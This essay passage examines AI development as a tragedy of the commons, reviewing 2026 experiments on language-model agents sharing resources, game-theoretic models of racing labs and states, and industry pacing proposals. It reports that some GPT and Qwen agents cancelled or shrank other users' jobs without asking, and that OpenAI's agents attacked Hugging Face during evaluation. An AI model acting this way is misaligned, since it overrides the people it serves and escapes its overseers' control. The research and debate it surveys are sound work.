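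*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, adds humanity to the game as a third player. In its overfishing example, humanity does worst when everyone overfishes, but each fisher still prefers that outcome to being the only one who holds back. In an AI race, almost everyone alive is a bystander. Russell said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

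Extinction would kill the racers too, so they have a stronger motive to agree than the herders upstream. A pact could remove the pressure to rush, which might lower the risk for everybody. But the racers would share an enormous prize, and might settle on a level of risk that billions of people with no share in the prize would refuse. The racers bear an even smaller share of lesser harms, such as mass unemployment, and a pact among them offers outsiders little protection from these.

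### AI agents as the herders

In the more literal use of the comparison, the AI systems are the herders. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 1993 paper by Turner, who argued that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could reproduce the tragedy. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and his co-authors tested this with language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of agents share a renewable resource such as a stock of fish. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, but those models are now long out of date.

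Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted to know at what point the overuse begins. In each run, four copies of one model acted as small electricity producers. Each needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which left the four 11 kWh short in total. They could make up the difference from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for the whole group. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took, and they were not told that a run would last 24 rounds.

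The main comparison changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table gives the average shortfall below half full over ten runs, where 0 means the reserve never fell below half full and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Most the reserve could regain in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
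| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The agents maintained the reserve when it could replace what they needed, but ran it down when it could not. In the last condition, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, even though the shortage was small. At full capacity, they could have kept the reserve steady by each giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour of their 10 a night. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) also found that scarcity was decisive. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents.

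Unlike Hardin's herders, the energy agents did not do what was best even for themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players would keep the reserve going if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but would drain it about as badly as the models did if they valued it at 90 percent. Short-sightedness therefore explains the result better than selfishness does, although the agents may have misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More time to reason cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not help the other two models. The agents could not talk to or punish one another, and people in the same position in Ostrom's laboratory also did worse than selfish players should.

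Agents that can talk to one another fail in other ways. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinating agent that served all the users. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. In one of these, the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the budget was 100 million.

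With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, a team whose agents could send messages achieved 30 percent, and a team without messages achieved 7 percent. Inaction was a bigger problem than overuse. In larger teams, most agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times a night. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher.

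The teams also did worse than the coordinator when they shared a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar and a group order. Communication did not always help. With four of the five models, the clinic teams did at least as well without messages as with them, perhaps because all the agents could read the same patient notes. In group orders, agents often paid before reading a message that asked them to change something.

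Some of these failures are not tragedies of the commons. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When a sentence was added warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In a tragedy of the commons, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, so the crowding was a shared mistake. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the model Sol completed an average of 5.12 of 8 jobs when all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever it saw.

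Mistakes of this kind can be easy to correct. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. In the budget scenarios with four or eight users, Claude teams beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. A leader made no difference to the group orders, but a rule that blocked payment until an agent had read its messages helped. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own do not always have a team leader available. Whoever runs a shared computer can appoint one by adding an agent, but competing AI companies would have to agree on a leader or have a government impose one.

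## Whether racing developers would hold back, and under what rules

Competing AI companies may not need a leader or a government to restrain them if holding back is in their own interest. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma assume instead that racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. Researchers can now check that assumption with several economic models.

### Is racing always the best choice?

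Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy": several independent players, choices that harm the others, a dominant strategy to defect, a result that is worse for everyone than cooperation, and no way to enforce an agreement. He proves that when all five hold, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and he argues that AI development meets all five. A developer that speeds up may capture the whole market if its rivals hold back, and if they speed up, it must follow or become obsolete.

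The proof is valid, but it assumes that defecting is best for each developer whatever the others do, and from that it follows in one step that everybody defects. Dasdan argues informally that the assumption holds for AI, and he accepts that cooperation could be stable if it did not. His argument that the race makes everyone worse off also undermines the assumption. He thinks the winner of a hurried race will probably deploy a system it cannot control, so winning would harm even the winner. A developer who believed this would not rush ahead of rivals who were holding back, unless it thought it could win and still take care.

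Dasdan's main real-world evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But a drone does not usually endanger the army that launches it, whereas an AI system that escapes control could destroy its developer's entire business. Even a selfish herder does not add another animal if his share of the harm would exceed his gain, and a selfish developer might hold back for the same reason.

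### Two firms and a shared disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out when that prospect is enough to make firms slow down. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development, from a standstill to full speed, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises steadily at less than full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm passes the threshold, after which a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet.

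A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent and cuts its rival's by 30 percent. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed and that the hazard is the same anywhere above it. Each firm's profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both keep level with the threshold, which is called pacing.

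Racing together therefore earns the firms 5 extra points of growth a year but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both prefer the race, and no agreement to pace forever will last. Above 5 percent, both would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth, so it may pace only if the other does. This is much like an assurance game, in which the firms could end up either both racing or both pacing. A firm that is ahead is safe for as long as its lead lasts, so above 20 percent it does better to slow down even if its rival never will, and racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium.

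If the firms also discount future profits by 15 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the results below. The third column shows how far safety research can lag before two firms that are level with each other would rather race than wait for it. The last column shows how long firms can hide new capabilities before pacing breaks down.

| Hazard per year | Equilibria when capabilities are public | Longest wait the firms accept | Longest concealment pacing survives |
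|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 25% | Pacing | 5 years 6 months | Any length |

Concealment matters because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. With any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard. This result relies on a weaker test of equilibrium than the one that rules out mutual racing when capabilities are public. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models, but they assume that these models are harmless until deployed. That is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them.

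The model shows that racing need not be a dominant strategy, but it isn't very reassuring. A hazard of 4 percent a year counts as low here because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster, but over ten years it gives a one in three chance of disaster. Even at a high hazard, firms will keep racing if safety research is too far behind. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In this example, if the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits of 5 and 20 percent would fall to 2.5 and 10.

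### Two states and a moratorium

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two such states directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Each state either races to build superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. Whether the states race or pause then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

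For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two limits. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, there is also a range of these ratios in which it pauses while the weaker state races to catch up.

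A government that took extinction seriously would surely put the perceived cost above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that this cost is rising, but governments can found institutes and still race. The model also lets a state that pauses win without any risk. That makes pausing more attractive than a real ban, under which neither state would get superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

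### The hazard and the prize

Developers may race because they share the danger with others, or because they want to come first. Gan (2026) separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. The dangerous period starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a slower lab understands more when it reaches each dangerous level, but also spends longer at that level.

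Labs that chose one speed together would accept another month of delay if it raised the chance of survival by at least 0.25%, for example from 50% to 50.125%, which is just enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A racing lab would require an improvement of 8.3%, from 50% to about 54%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 makes up for the later profits, 0.5 arises because the lab counts only its own third of the losses its research may cause, and 7.5 arises because delay gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

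| What drives the labs | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard and contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would cut the risk from racing, assumed to be 75 percent, by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the cut. If each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the cut. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes in effect values the prize three times as much. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent. When Gan instead assumes a 25 percent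 risk from racing, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first, 20 percent if second, and 44 percent on average.

One lab's restraint achieves little. If one of the three drops to the common-rule level alone, the other two still compete for the prize and cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The number of labs also matters, as it did with the herders. The risk is 53 percent when two labs race and 81 percent when four do.

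Gan's inputs are illustrative, as he says. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore what remained to be explained, rather than a measured effect. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest fits the assumption about research. The common rule is also close to a halt, since it leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for research. A milder rule that delays the end by at most a year still leaves a 47 percent risk.

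### Do private and public interests diverge?

One might object that a developer has nearly the same interest in a safe speed as everybody else, because its executives would also die in a catastrophe. Much of the benefit of faster progress would go to customers, so a developer might even move more slowly than is best for society.

Gan's figures support the first half of this objection when there is no contest. Labs that share the hazard but gain nothing by coming first run a 12 percent risk, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. A prize for coming first moves the labs' choices much further from the public interest.

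His model leaves out customers, so it cannot settle the second half, but a rough calculation helps. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.06 percent a month. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, each month of delay would let 0.06 percent of the population die. Gan's figures imply that, at racing speed, a month's delay raises everyone's chance of survival by about 2 percentage points, or a little over 1 point if the overall risk is 25 percent. Either gain is much larger than the loss from delay. Somebody who thinks a month's delay raises the chance of survival by less than 0.06 points should want developers to hurry, and would have no reason to see the race as a tragedy of the commons.

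### The 2026 proposals and Ostrom's principles

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which is a sensible aim in an assurance game.

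In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing to put outside evaluators inside every leading company, then set common limits on speed for companies in democracies, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, has no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

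Monitoring is the Ostrom principle that the proposals come closest to meeting. By October, Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its employees, and kept no right to veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, though it can ask them to delay publication. In Ostrom's herder game, fines worked only if the agency was right more than three quarters of the time. Evaluators who can watch a training run should judge more accurately than those who see only the finished product. But rivals also need to learn what the evaluators find, because a company that can't see whether others are pacing has little reason to pace itself. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits.

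Boundaries are a bigger problem, because all six signatories are American and Chinese developers could catch up while the signatories held back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This may be true while Chinese companies are behind and depend on American work, but a US slowdown would not slow a company that can advance on its own.

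None of the proposals has graduated sanctions. Amodei has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, which is a severe penalty for a first offence. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's results, the threat that sustains pacing is even harsher, because both firms race forever after any departure. An AI agreement would need something closer to the Spanish irrigators' small fines, such as a short delay to the offender's next release, because companies will sometimes misjudge how capable a model is.

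AI companies' right to organize is in dispute. They asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law to slow down together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether companies need special protection, since existing law may already permit genuine safety cooperation. At Mawelle, officials overruled a limit that the fishers wanted. The government has a better reason to be wary of AI companies, because companies allowed to agree on speed might also agree on prices. Ostrom excluded groups with that much market power from her study.

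Critics say that pacing protects the companies already in front. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Amodei lends the critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gan's results add to the worry because risk falls in his model when there are fewer labs, and a cartel could cite that result to defend itself.

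Their criticism applies to some forms of pacing more than others. A rule that freezes everyone's speed keeps the leader in front, but a limit on the most advanced capabilities restrains only those who have reached it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the weaker firm races until it has caught up, while the leader eventually waits or keeps to the safety threshold, so pacing reduces the leader's advantage instead of protecting it. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Publication would help newcomers too, though in practice labs publish late and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A government can also limit research without letting companies discuss prices.

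For now, companies slow down alone or not at all. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If such a delay set one of Gan's three labs back by six weeks, the risk would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, or to 72 percent if all three were set back. Amodei now wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*). OpenAI's leaders want labs to prove their safety measures before they build more capable systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's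 plan regulatory capture.
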